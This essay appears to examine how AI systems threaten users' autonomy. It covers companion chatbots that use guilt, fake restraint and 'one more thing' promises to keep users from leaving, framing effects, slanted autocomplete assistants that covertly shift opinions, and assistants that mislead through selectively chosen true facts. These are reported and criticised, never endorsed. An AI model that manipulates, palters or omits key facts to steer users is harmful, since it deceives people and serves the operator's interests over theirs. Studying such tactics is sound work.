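Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai offer friendship, romance or emotional support from a chatbot. Most make money from subscriptions, advertising or in-app purchases, so they earn more when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines what these apps do when a user tries to leave.

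The researchers first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. They searched for 60 common farewells and found at least one in 23 per cent of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12 per cent of conversations in each of two other collections. More than half of the longest conversations included a farewell.

They then tested six popular apps, with 200 conversations on each. A language model, GPT-4o, played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion, and sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". Two coders classified the companion's replies to these farewells. On five of the apps, 374 of the 1,000 replies contained at least one manipulative tactic. The rate was 59 per cent on PolyBuzz, 57 on Talkie, 31 on Replika, 26.5 on Character.ai and 13.5 on Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on mental health, produced none. The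 paper's abstract calls these "real farewells", although GPT-4o sent them all.

To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 people chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion that ran on GPT-4, and then say goodbye. Jessie answered with either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative replies, assigned at random. Participants could then leave or continue for up to ten minutes.

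| Tactic | Example from the experiment | Share of manipulative replies on the apps | Average time in the chat after the goodbye |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | "Goodbye and take care" | n/a | 16 seconds |
| Suggesting that the user is leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 43 seconds |
| Suggesting that leaving hurts the companion | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 42 seconds |
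| Pressing for an answer | "I didn't even get an answer!" | 20% | 55 seconds |
| Fear of missing out | "I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 98 seconds |
| Pretending to restrain the user | "Grabs you by the arm" | 13% | 63 seconds |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Not tested | 3% | Not tested |

The shares add up to more than 100 per cent, presumably because some replies combined tactics. All five tactics kept people in the chat longer. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) reported that engagement after the goodbye rose up to 14-fold, but that figure refers to the number of messages, which rose from an average of 0.2 to 3.6 when the AI promised one more thing. Time in the chat rose only about sixfold.

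Participants also rated how they felt when Jessie replied. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed for one more thing. Anger helped explain why people sent more messages and words, but not why they stayed longer. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained the effect. De Freitas and colleagues also read 250 conversations in which participants had answered the manipulative reply. Three-quarters of these participants repeated that they were leaving, and 43 per cent were polite about it. When Jessie pretended to grab one participant by the arm, the participant offered to talk again "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST".

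A second experiment, with 1,160 people, compared the promise of one more thing with a neutral goodbye after 5 or 15 minutes of chat. The promise worked equally well after both, so it doesn't seem to require a long acquaintance. It made people more curious but no more likely to expect to enjoy continuing.

In a third experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange from a fictional app. When the app pleaded with the user not to leave or pretended to restrain them, readers became more inclined to stop using the app, warn others about it and hold the company liable. The promise of one more thing was the tactic that kept users longest. Readers rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but it had no significant effect on these other judgements, which made it one of the least risky tactics for the company.

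These experiments have two weaknesses. Participants said goodbye because the researchers told them to, so many had not decided to leave. The neutral reply also closed the conversation, whereas each manipulative reply gave participants something to answer. An innocent question, such as where they were going, might also have kept some of them talking for a minute, so the experiments don't show how much of the extra time was due to manipulation.

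### Was the reply manipulative?

A companion app's "Please don't leave, I need you!" is an entreaty like the wife's plea to her husband, but her plea gives him a reason to act because she really would suffer. Nobody has good evidence that an app suffers when a user logs off, so any guilt the user feels is misplaced, and the app's plea is manipulative under the faulty-state test. In the experiment, the plea apparently did not work through guilt, though people who have talked to the same companion for months might respond differently.

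The promise of "one more thing" is harder to judge. A friend who says this has usually remembered something, so a curious listener has a fair reason to wait. If the app has nothing in particular to say and generates something only because the user waited, the promise was false, and so was the user's reason for staying. The hidden-influence test is less useful here because users can see that the message is meant to keep them there, though they may not see that the company profits if they stay.

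The timing of these replies also counts against them, since they come after the user has decided to leave. *On Leaving Well Enough Alone* criticises American state laws that make women view an ultrasound before an abortion, because the image is meant to change a choice they have already made rather than help them make it. Supporters of these laws could answer that the image is relevant and that people may reconsider a decision until they act on it. A companion app that pretends to grab the user's arm has no such defence, because the gesture gives him no information relevant to whether he should go.

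### What is a minute worth?

The tactics delayed people by between 26 and 82 seconds on average. De Freitas and colleagues paid participants an unannounced bonus of 17 cents for each extra minute. At that rate, the longest average delay was worth about 23 cents. Someone who missed the last bus because of the delay would have suffered a definite loss, but most people would never notice the difference.

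A person delayed by 82 seconds every evening would lose about eight hours in a year, assuming the trick still worked after hundreds of uses. Dependence on a companion would be a more serious harm, but the evidence is limited. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Supplementary Report* (2026) lists prolonged conversations among the design features associated with emotional risks. It says there is little evidence so far that such features cause harm across the population, although a growing number of studies find a correlation between chatbot use and emotional harm.

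The damage to autonomy is easier to identify here than in the savings case, where the woman had no settled view about the two accounts. A user who says goodbye has announced a decision, and the reply is an attempt to reverse it. Even so, the damage may be slight. Most participants who answered Jessie insisted that they were leaving, so at worst they spent a minute defending a decision that remained their own. We think of a neighbour who won't let a conversation end as tiresome rather than controlling. But if someone stayed up another hour each night because she believed her companion would be lonely, she would have lost some control over when she went to bed, even if she slept late and felt no worse the next day.

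### Emotional design and consent

*Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026) lists such tactics among many others. The study, written for the Center for Democracy and Technology, a non-profit in Washington, defines dark patterns as deceptive or manipulative design choices that may undermine users' autonomy *or* well-being, so a design can count as one without leaving anyone worse off.

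The researchers collected patterns that others had described in websites, games and other technologies, and identified 37 that could apply to chatbots. These fall into five groups: exploiting personal data, misleading users, prolonging use, creating a false emotional connection and pressing people to pay. The researchers give examples but don't measure how common the patterns are, and they describe the effects on users as hypothetical.

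Joshi and colleagues argue that knowing you are talking to a chatbot doesn't make you immune to its emotional appeals, because people still return favours and respond to apparent rapport. The polite farewells to Jessie support this. They also say that a chatbot may produce a dark pattern that nobody planned, but that differences between platforms show how much design choices matter. The difference between PolyBuzz and Flourish is consistent with this, but it doesn't show which design choices caused it.

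They accept that some users welcome emotional language and simulated vulnerability, but they object to making these the default, since companies can exploit the resulting attachment to get users' time, data or money. They recommend keeping role-play and simulated emotion off until users turn them on, and having chatbots offer natural breaks and easy ways to leave.

Requiring users to switch these features on checks that they are open to emotional influence, but one setting can't cover everything the companion does later. Suppose a man chooses a jealous vampire as his companion. If he says goodnight and the vampire pretends to seize his arm, he may enjoy it as people enjoy a horror film. De Freitas and colleagues chose popular characters at random on three of the apps, so some of the replies they classified as manipulative may have been what a character's fans wanted. But people who agree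 to be frightened by a horror film would still object if an usher blocked the exit. The app could let the vampire sulk for one line and then end the chat.

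## When does the framing of a choice damage autonomy?

Framing a choice, in the narrow sense, means describing the facts in one set of words rather than another without leaving any out. A surgeon who says that 90 per cent of patients survive an operation gives the same information as one who says that 10 per cent die. Failing to mention the deaths among older patients would be an omission rather than framing in this sense. Researchers often use the word more loosely. *Framing Matters* (2026) argues that work on language models tends to confuse framing with persuasion or with changes in the facts.

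Framing is a problem for autonomy because people's choices seem to depend on it. A patient who changes her mind after learning that an operation is riskier than she thought is responding to a reason. But if she changes her mind because the surgeon described the same odds as a chance of dying instead of a chance of surviving, it is hard to see what reason she has responded to.

### The disease problem

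The best-known example comes from Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes for fighting it. One group, of 152, read about the lives each programme would save, and the other, of 155, read about the deaths.

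| Programme | Described by lives saved | Chose it | Described by deaths | Chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | 200 people will be saved | 72% | 400 people will die | 22% |
| Risky | 1/3 chance that all 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that nobody is | 28% | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 do | 78% |

Each row describes a single programme. If 200 of the 600 people are saved, the other 400 die. The risky programme has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody, however we describe it. On average it saves 200 people, the same as the certain programme, so a student could reasonably prefer either. But it is hard to justify switching from the certain programme to the risky one just because the outcomes are described in deaths instead of survivors.

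Tversky and Kahneman explain the reversal by saying that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from some starting point, and that each further gain or loss matters less than the one before. Saving 200 people therefore feels more than a third as good as saving 600, which favours the certain programme, while 400 deaths feel more than two-thirds as bad as 600, which favours the gamble. They found the same reversal among university teachers and doctors.

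The two descriptions are equivalent only if "200 people will be saved" means exactly 200. Readers are supposed to treat the estimates as exact, but someone reading quickly might take the phrase to mean at least 200. The wording would then have misled that reader about the facts as well as swayed his choice.

### Every answer has some wording

An autonomy standard can't treat framing as wrong in itself, because anyone who describes a choice has to word it somehow. The surgeon has to mention survival or death, and if she mentions both, one must come first. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation, some defenders of nudges go further and argue that deliberately choosing a frame isn't manipulative, since some frame is often unavoidable.

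The entry answers with the case of Jones, who is travelling to a job interview in a crowded subway car. He can't avoid bumping into the other passengers, one of whom is a rival for the job, but this doesn't entitle him to bump his rival out of the door just before it closes. Similarly, the surgeon can't avoid influencing the patient through wording, but this doesn't entitle the surgeon to pick whichever wording gets her to agree. We can still object to how someone chose the frame.

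An AI assistant may not have chosen its words the way Jones chose to push. If it says "survive" only because the word is common in its training data, its influence is like the ordinary jostling of the crowd. But if its training rewarded answers that got users to open account A, it uses the word because of the word's effect on people, and in that respect it is more like Jones.

Some wordings also help people to see what matters. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's problems, 150 people each made two decisions at the same time. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25 per cent chance of winning $1,000, and the second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $1,000. Nearly three-quarters took the sure gain and gambled on the loss. Together, these choices give a 25 per cent chance of winning $240 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $760. The opposite pair, which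 only 3 per cent chose, gives the same chances of winning $250 and losing $750, so it is better whether they win or lose. When Tversky and Kahneman described the combined results to 86 other people, all of them chose the better pair.

The combined description is also a frame, but it gives the totals that most people had failed to work out. The equivalent for the woman with $10,000 to save would be telling her that either account will leave her with $10,400. An adviser who could easily have said this can't defend a more confusing answer by pointing out that every answer has to be worded somehow.

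### When a wording gives a reason

One reply to the worry about framing is that two descriptions of the same facts can give a listener different information. Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie argue in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames* (2006) that speakers choose their words for reasons, so the choice gives listeners a clue about what the speaker knows or thinks. For example, people are more likely to call a glass "half empty" if it used to be full. Someone who hears "half empty" can therefore reasonably guess that somebody has been drinking from the glass, even though "half full" would have described the same amount of water.

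Neil Levy (2019) defends nudges on similar grounds in *Nudge, Nudge, Wink, Wink*. He argues that many nudges work by giving people reasons, since the way someone presents an option can amount to a recommendation. If a surgeon you trust describes an operation in terms of survival, you may take her to be recommending it. You would then be relying on her judgement, as people do whenever they take advice.

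Suppose a savings account has no fixed charge, only a penalty for missing a deadline, and 3 in 100 customers pay it. One adviser might reassure a careful saver by telling her that 97 in 100 customers never pay a charge. Another might tell a forgetful saver that 3 in 100 do pay, so that she puts the deadline in her diary. Both frames are good advice if the adviser has thought about the person he is advising. Neither seems to damage the saver's autonomy, even though each is meant to affect how she feels about the penalty.

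This defence works only if the speaker chose the wording for a reason that bears on the listener's choice. If the assistant says "97 in 100" because the phrase sells accounts, the saver may still take it as reassurance and mistake a sales technique for advice, even though nobody has judged that she is unlikely to miss the deadline. Information leakage then makes the framing worse, because it lets a true sentence leave her with an unjustified belief.

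An assistant might also take its wording from the user. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) tested language models on political questions and found that politically loaded terms in a question moved the models' answers towards the position those terms signal. If something similar happens with financial advice, a woman who asks how much she would lose by opening account B may get an answer about losses and mistake her own assumption for the assistant's opinion.

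Models can change the framing of a text without being asked to. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, had four models summarise news interviews and product reviews, and used another model to classify the tone of each text as positive, neutral or negative. The summary's tone differed from the original's in about 22 per cent of cases. Most of these changes were to or from neutral, and very few were from positive to negative or the reverse. The models are old and mostly small. A change of tone may also come from leaving things out, and the researchers didn't test whether it affected readers.

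### The wording answer

The other reply is that someone may choose a frame because it works, regardless of what it conveys. This better describes the wording answer in the savings case, which presents $20 of interest as something the saver earns with A and loses with B, and mentions A's charge only in passing.

Both phrases about interest refer to the same $20, the difference between $420 and $400. B takes nothing from her, so she "loses" only by comparison with A. The assistant could equally have said that A loses her $20 in charges and B saves her $20. Tversky and Kahneman note that people generally mind losing a sum of money more than they enjoy winning it, so the word "loses" probably makes B look worse than "earns less" would. She might even count the $20 twice and think that A's interest puts her $40 ahead, so that the charge would seem to cancel only half of that.

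Under the faulty-state test, the answer is manipulative if it misdirects her attention. The interest and the charge are worth the same amount, but the assistant describes the interest twice, vividly, and mentions the charge only briefly. In the variant, where the charge is only $5, the interest deserves more of her attention, so this objection is weaker. She could still complain if she came away thinking A was $35 better when it is only $15 better.

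The hidden-influence test is harder to apply. She can see the word "loses" but may not notice its effect on her, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, the test handles framing well. On the other hand, she has all the figures and could find out in half a minute that the accounts are equal, so the influence may be too easy to discover to count as hidden. But she could find that out without working out why A had looked better.

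Sunstein's reason-engagement test gives an uncertain result because engagement is a matter of degree. The fear answer made her think about illness, whereas this one keeps her thinking about interest and charges, as she should. It biases her judgement without bypassing it. But the choice requires only about as much reflection as a short subtraction, and the assistant has made that subtraction slightly harder than necessary.

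Like the fear answer, the wording answer fails the carelessness test if the assistant's training rewarded only sales of A, but it passes the informed-endorsement test.

To count as damaging her autonomy under the standard reconstructed from Mill, the answer would also have to be one she would reject once she understood how it had influenced her. Some people would not mind a salesman's choice of verb, but others would be annoyed to learn that an assistant they had asked for help had made two equal accounts look unequal. The wording answer is therefore a weaker case of damage to autonomy than the fear answer, and how weak depends partly on the person.

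### Showing her both wordings

We can try to find out whether the wording made a difference with a reversal check, showing the user both descriptions to see whether her choice holds. Before the woman opens account A, the app could tell her that A loses her $20 in charges while B saves her $20, and mention the interest in passing. If she switches to B, her preference for A depended on the wording, and if she still wants A, we have some evidence that it didn't.

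If she switches when the wording changes, that shows only that she hadn't yet found a reason of her own strong enough to hold her to her first choice. It doesn't show that that choice was a mistake, or which description was fairer. The accounts are equally good, so she has no reason to prefer either, and almost anything could tip her, including which account comes first in a list.

If she sticks with A, however, she may simply not want to revisit her decision. Researchers can avoid this problem by showing each wording to different people, as Tversky and Kahneman did. In their experiment, 72 per cent chose the certain programme when they read about lives saved and 22 per cent when they read about deaths. If the two groups were alike, at least 50 in every 100 people would have chosen differently under the other wording. But we can't tell which 50, so this method can show that an assistant's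 phrasing sways its users without showing that it swayed this woman.

The check also misses anything the two wordings have in common. If both descriptions began with a paragraph about her children falling ill, or neither mentioned the charge, she could make the same choice under both and still have been manipulated. An operator that wanted to sell A could also make the second description dull. Where a single plain sentence is enough, such as one giving the final balance in each account, it is probably better to show people that than two slanted ones.

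Users can run the same check on their adviser by asking a question in both ways. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) did this with language models, describing high-stakes decisions once as gains and once as losses, with the same probabilities. The models' recommendation changed in 2,153 of 6,644 cases, or 32 per cent. Nearly all the changes were between "uncertain" and a definite yes or no, so the models rarely switched from yes to no or the reverse. Putting the probabilities into a standard form reduced the rate of change from 34 per cent to 7 per cent. These results isolate the effect of framing, but on a model's advice, and the person who receives that advice may never learn that another phrasing would have produced a different answer.

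Framing may sway people less when they know more about a choice. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) let people open up to four cards of information before deciding. Those who opened one card or none chose the safe option 69 per cent of the time when the wording was about gains and 49 per cent when it was about losses. There was no clear gap among decisions made after opening more cards. But the topic or order of the scenarios could explain the gap as well as the wording could. The gain wording was always used for an outbreak and a fund, which came first, and the loss wording for a storm and a wildfire, which came last, when people were opening fewer cards.

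### Writing assistants with a slant

The best-known experiments on covert influence by AI use software that suggests how to continue a sentence. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others used an assistant based on GPT-3, an early language model, that suggested text whenever they paused. The researchers had secretly instructed the assistant to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

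People who wrote with a slanted assistant were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue for its side in any given sentence. They were also more likely to agree with it afterwards. In a survey, 45 per cent of those whose assistant favoured social media said it was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who wrote alone. The shifts in opinion were small, at 0.22 standard deviations for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one.

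Few participants noticed the slant. Only 10 per cent of those whose assistant was slanted towards their own opinion said that its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable, compared with 30 per cent of those whose assistant was slanted against it.

*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes a larger study that some of the same researchers, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci, published in March 2026. In the first of two experiments, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in schools, some with an assistant whose suggestions favoured the tests. Those with the assistant ended up nearly half a point more favourable to the tests on a five-point scale than those who wrote alone. The shift occurred even among the roughly 30 per cent who accepted none of the suggestions.

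The second experiment involved 1,097 people and four topics, including the death penalty and fracking. The researchers had asked for participants' opinions weeks earlier, so they could measure how far each person moved, which wasn't possible in the 2023 study. People who used the assistant again moved towards its view, while those without one didn't. Most users thought the assistant was balanced and denied that it had influenced them. Neither warning them about the bias beforehand nor explaining it afterwards reduced the shift. The experiment didn't test how long the shift lasted.

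Mor Naaman, who worked on both studies, calls this "the subtlest of manipulations" in Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. But assistants with opposite slants suggested different arguments, so their users read about different things, such as online communities or cyberbullying. This isn't framing in the narrow sense, and part of the effect may have been ordinary persuasion by arguments people hadn't considered.

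The 2026 study partly separates the effect of the arguments' content from the effect of their delivery. In the first experiment, one group read the assistant's arguments as a list before writing, and their opinions shifted less than those of people who saw the arguments as suggestions. This suggests that delivery had an effect beyond that of the content. However, that effect came from the timing and setting of the suggestions, not from a choice between equivalent wordings.

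*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation based on interviews with 19 people who had just used such an assistant and on records of 1,291 writing sessions from the 2023 experiment. The suggestions arrived while people were still working out what to say, so they broke off their thinking to read them. They then asked themselves whether they agreed, and often accepted anything that wasn't plainly wrong. One participant, P15, had meant to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted a series of criticisms because they "weren't wrong". Participants felt in control throughout because they could delete anything they didn't like.

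This is a difficulty for the reason-engagement test because the writers used their judgement on every sentence, but the assistant had largely decided what they were judging. A friend who keeps finishing your sentences has a similar influence, but you know the friend's opinions and can allow for them.

The failure of the warnings matters for the hidden-influence test. If people shift just as far after being told about the slant, secrecy can't fully explain how the slant works, and disclosure won't be enough to protect them. The result is ambiguous under the second half of the standard reconstructed from Mill. People who kept their new opinion after an explanation may have decided that the arguments were good, or they may have been unable to undo an influence they would have preferred to avoid.

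### How much can wording do alone?

A few experiments come closer to varying only the frame. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 336 Americans discussed defence spending with one of three chatbots. All three were supposed to give the same accurate budget facts, but one presented them in terms of pacifist values and favoured cuts, one appealed to economic conservatism and favoured increases, and one was neutral. People's preferred spending moved in the direction their chatbot favoured. But a third of the conservatives who talked to the chatbot favouring cuts, and more than half of the liberals who talked to the one favouring increases, held more firmly to their original views.

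Wise and colleagues conclude that framing alone can sway people. That is probably too strong, because the chatbot that favoured cuts also talked about spending the money on schools and health care, which draws attention to a different consequence of the decision rather than rewording the same one. Still, people who recognise a frame as the other side's seem able to resist it, which they could hardly do if the wording only changed from "earns less" to "loses".

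*Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) reports 2,400 judgements of true and false claims that the researchers had reworded to sound, for example, emotional, authoritative or widely accepted. The rewording affected how often people believed the false claims but had no reliable effect on the true ones. The effect on false claims only just reached statistical significance, so the contrast may not hold up. Presenting a claim as widely accepted also gives people new information, true or false, about who believes it.

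Among studies of writing assistants, *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing pure rewording. In the study, 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs on political issues. An AI then produced its own version of each from the full paragraph, a few notes, or just a number showing how far the writer agreed. Writers could edit the AI version but did so only 23 per cent of the time. Readers who didn't know which versions were the AI's thought those versions came from people with more extreme and more confident opinions. The differences were smallest, but still present, when the AI only rewrote the writer's own paragraph.

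The study measured what readers thought of the writers, not whether the writers changed their minds, but it bears on what people would accept on reflection. Most writers disliked the idea of an AI making their politics seem more extreme. Yet they preferred its version to their own 63 per cent of the time, often saying that it expressed their opinion better, and in a second experiment warnings about the distortion made no reliable difference. Whether these writers seem to accept the influence therefore depends on whether we ask them about it in general or show them the paragraph it produced.

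## When does selective emphasis on true facts damage autonomy?

Selective emphasis means stating only true facts, chosen to favour one side. It differs from framing in the narrow sense, which leaves nothing out. The one-sided answer in the savings case uses selective emphasis because it gives three true facts in account A's favour but omits A's $20 charge.

Leaving things out can't be wrong in itself, because nobody can mention everything. Whether an omission misleads people depends largely on what they expect from the speaker.

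### Advocates, summaries and advisers

A defence barrister dwells on the gaps in the prosecution's evidence and passes over the rest. The jury knows she is doing this, and the prosecutor will supply whatever she leaves out. Similarly, someone who reads "Five reasons to open account A" on a bank's website knows that the bank wrote it and that there may be reasons against opening the account.

A summary has to omit most of what it summarises. An editor who cuts a 300-page report to one page can still choose what to keep based on its importance, regardless of which side it helps. If most of the evidence in the report points one way, the page should reflect that.

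But when an adviser seems neutral, people draw conclusions from what he doesn't mention. If you ask a friend which of two accounts to open and she says nothing about charges, you will probably assume there aren't any worth mentioning. The three facts in the one-sided answer would mislead few people on a billboard, but they mislead the woman because she thinks the assistant has looked at both accounts for her.

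An AI assistant can play all of these roles in one afternoon. If the woman asks it for the best case for account A so that she can argue with her brother, she wants a one-sided answer. If she asks which account to open, she wants an adviser. A one-sided answer becomes a problem when the operator has made the assistant an advocate and she still thinks it is an adviser.

### Mill on suppressing facts

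In chapter 2 of *On Liberty*, Mill says that someone who knows only his own side of a case knows little of it, because he has no grounds for preferring it if he can't answer the reasons against it. He thinks a violent conflict between two half-truths does less damage than the "quiet suppression" of one of them.

At the end of the second chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill counts suppressing facts or arguments among the gravest offences a person can commit in a discussion, along with arguing sophistically and misrepresenting an opponent's opinion. But he adds that people who are neither ignorant nor incompetent do these things all the time in perfect good faith, so we can rarely be sure enough to blame them, and the law has even less business interfering. He also thinks such offences are usually impossible to prove unless the offender gives himself away.

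These reasons for leniency apply unevenly to an AI assistant. An operator that instructs its assistant never to mention the charge isn't acting in good faith, and the written instruction is the kind of proof Mill thought we would usually lack. But if the assistant merely learned in training that answers that left out the charge sold more accounts, perhaps nobody decided to suppress anything. The operator would then be more like a partisan who has stopped noticing the arguments against him, except that it can easily test whether its assistant leaves things out.

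A developer has reason to run that test. *Machine Bullshit* (2025), which examines language models' indifference to truth, found that reinforcement learning from human feedback made assistants more prone to "paltering", or misleading people with true statements. If so, a model may emphasize facts selectively even when its developer didn't ask it to and isn't selling anything.

Mill was also writing about controversy, where opponents can answer each other. *Truth, Discussion, and Free Speech in On Liberty II* reads chapter 2 as an argument from the value of truth and denies that it defends free speech in today's broad sense, though it suggests that chapter 3 may well contain such a defence. On this reading, Mill's tolerance of one-sided arguers doesn't obviously extend to a paid adviser in a private conversation, where no opponent can reply.

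### Five facts out of ten

A calculation shows how far true statements can mislead someone who reasons well. Suppose the assistant knows ten relevant facts about a different pair of accounts, five favouring A and five favouring B. Each fact in A's favour doubles the odds that A is the better account, and each fact in B's favour halves them. The facts are independent, so a careful reasoner can multiply their effects.

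The user begins at even odds that A is better. The assistant tells her only the five facts that favour A, and each one doubles the odds, so she ends at 32 to 1, or about 97 per cent confident that A is better. If the assistant had also told her the other five facts, each would have halved the odds, bringing her back to even odds.

Every statement she heard was true, and she multiplied correctly. Her mistake was treating the five facts as a fair sample of what the assistant knew.

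If she knows how the assistant selects its facts, she can correct for it. Suppose she knows that there are ten facts and that the assistant reports all those that favour A and no others. When it reports five, she can work out that the other five favour B, and she returns to even odds. If she knows only that it stops once it has found five facts for A, some of the unreported facts may also favour A, so the correction is smaller. Suppose each fact has a two-thirds chance of favouring whichever account is better. The assistant would then find at least five facts for A about 92 per cent of the time if A is better, and about 21 per cent of the time if B is. Hearing five should therefore raise her odds on A to about 4.3 to 1.

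An open advocate's case is still evidence, but much weaker evidence than the same facts from someone impartial. A listener who knows she is hearing an advocate can try to discount what he says, but the woman with the savings has no reason to.

We can also use the calculation to judge summaries. A summary that gave two facts for each account would leave out six of the ten and still leave the user at even odds, as the full set would. But equal space isn't always fair. If seven of the ten facts favoured A, the full set would put the odds at 16 to 1, while a summary with two facts on each side would still leave her at even odds. Facts also usually differ in weight. One fact that divided the odds by 32 would cancel all five on the other side, so an assistant could mislead her just as badly by leaving out only that fact.

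### A prosecutor who hides nothing

In the ten-fact example, the user goes wrong because she doesn't know how the assistant chose its facts. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that one person can steer another who does know how the information was chosen. In its example, a prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible, while a judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. Both know that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. The judge considers wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals equally bad, so she convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence.

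With no evidence, she acquits everyone. If the prosecutor's investigation always revealed the truth, she would convict the 30 per cent who are guilty. But the prosecutor can choose what to investigate, for example which forensic tests to order and which witnesses to call, although the law makes him report the full outcome. He does best with an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven of the innocent. The results for 100 defendants are as follows:

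| Outcome of the investigation | Guilty | Innocent | Chance of guilt | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points to guilt | 30 | 30 | 50% | Convict |
| Points to innocence | 0 | 40 | 0% | Acquit |

The judge convicts 60 of 100 defendants, although she knows that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. Each verdict is reasonable given the evidence. The prosecutor groups the guilty with just enough innocent people to bring the chance of guilt down to the lowest level at which she will convict.

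Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the judge convicts when guilt and innocence are equally likely, but the result barely changes without this assumption. If the investigation pointed to guilt for only 29 of the innocent defendants, the chance of guilt would be just over half and she would still convict 59 defendants.

The example also shows that steering can leave the person steered no worse off. With no evidence, the judge acquits everyone and gets 70 cases right, because 70 of the defendants are innocent. With the prosecutor's evidence, she convicts 30 guilty people and acquits 40 innocent ones, again getting 70 right. But the 30 innocent people she now convicts are much worse off.

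The prosecutor selects what to find out but conceals no results, unlike the assistant that reports five facts out of ten. An operator could do something similar by having its assistant look up interest rates but not charges, and then honestly report everything it found. Kamenica and Gentzkow apply their model to the studies that lobbyists fund and to the free trials that sellers offer.

Any test of manipulation has to allow for steering that succeeds without any fault in the hearer's reasoning. The judge has no false belief or misplaced emotion, so the prosecutor passes the faulty-state test. He also passes the hidden-influence test, because she knows exactly what he is doing, and the reason-engagement test, because his method works only if she thinks carefully. Only the interested-adviser test clearly counts against him.

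The prosecutor seems to do nothing to the judge's autonomy if she could order a better investigation and doesn't bother. If she has to rely on him, however, he controls what she can learn, and through that he largely controls how often she convicts. Her complaint would then be like that of someone who reasons well about a poor set of options. Successful steering doesn't prove that someone was manipulated, but a person can reason well and still be under someone else's control.

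### The one-sided answer

The higher interest rate is the only one of the three facts in the one-sided answer that distinguishes A from B. The sound bank and the good app are no reason to choose A, because B has them too. But people assume that an adviser comparing two things will mention points on which they differ, so she is likely to conclude that B's bank is less sound or its app worse. The answer makes A's bank and app look like reasons to choose A, and it omits the charge that cancels out the higher rate.

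Under the faulty-state test this is manipulative, since she ends up falsely believing that A is the better account. In the variant, where the charge is only $5, A is better. But she will probably still think that A has no charge and that B is worse in other ways, so she would be choosing the better account for mistaken reasons.

The hidden-influence test counts more clearly against the one-sided answer than against the wording answer, which gives the reader all the figures she needs to do the subtraction. The one-sided answer omits the charge, so she can't find it there however carefully she reads. She could read the bank's terms, but she asked the assistant so that she wouldn't have to. To say that the one-sided answer fails the test, we would still need to show that the operator intended to hide the charge, or drop the requirement that somebody did.

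As with the wording answer, the carelessness test counts against this answer but the informed-endorsement test doesn't. Under Tarsney's separate definition of deception, the answer is deceptive, even in the variant, if it makes her more confident that A has no charge.

The reason-engagement test gives the least expected result. The fear answer distracted the woman from the accounts, whereas the one-sided answer gets her to think about interest, safety and convenience, all sensible considerations. If the test measures only how much she reflects, the one-sided answer passes. Yet it seems odd to say an adviser has engaged someone's judgement when he has left out the one fact she needed to judge well.

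Mill says that people have no grounds for preferring an opinion until they can answer the reasons against it. If he is right, engaging someone's judgement has to include giving them relevant considerations to weigh. An adviser needn't list every consideration, but he shouldn't withhold one that would change the balance from a person who is relying on him to mention it. On this reading, the one-sided answer meets the first condition of the standard reconstructed from Mill. It very probably meets the second, because few people would accept the influence once they learned that an adviser had kept a charge from them. The one-sided answer is therefore a clearer case of damage to autonomy than the wording answer, even though it contains nothing frightening and no slanted phrases.

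Whether selective emphasis damages the woman's autonomy depends on the assistant's role. If the page were headed "Why our partner bank recommends account A", she would know to look elsewhere for the drawbacks and would have little reason to complain, though she might still wish the assistant had been more helpful.

### How facts persuade

In experiments, conversational AI is most persuasive when it gives many facts. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models about a political issue. The models argued for an assigned position, and people rated their agreement with it before and after. The researchers randomly assigned each model one of eight strategies, including storytelling, appealing to the listener's moral values, and giving facts and evidence. They compared these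 with a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible.

The instruction to give facts worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 percentage points relative to a control group. This was 27 per cent more than the basic instruction, which moved opinion by 8.3 points. Appeals to moral values did worse than the basic instruction. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point, whichever method the researchers used. Each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points.

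That is much less than a doubling of the odds. A percentage point of agreement isn't a probability, but people evidently respond to each new fact much less than the user in the ten-fact calculation does. They may already know some of the facts, doubt others, or suspect that they are hearing only one side.

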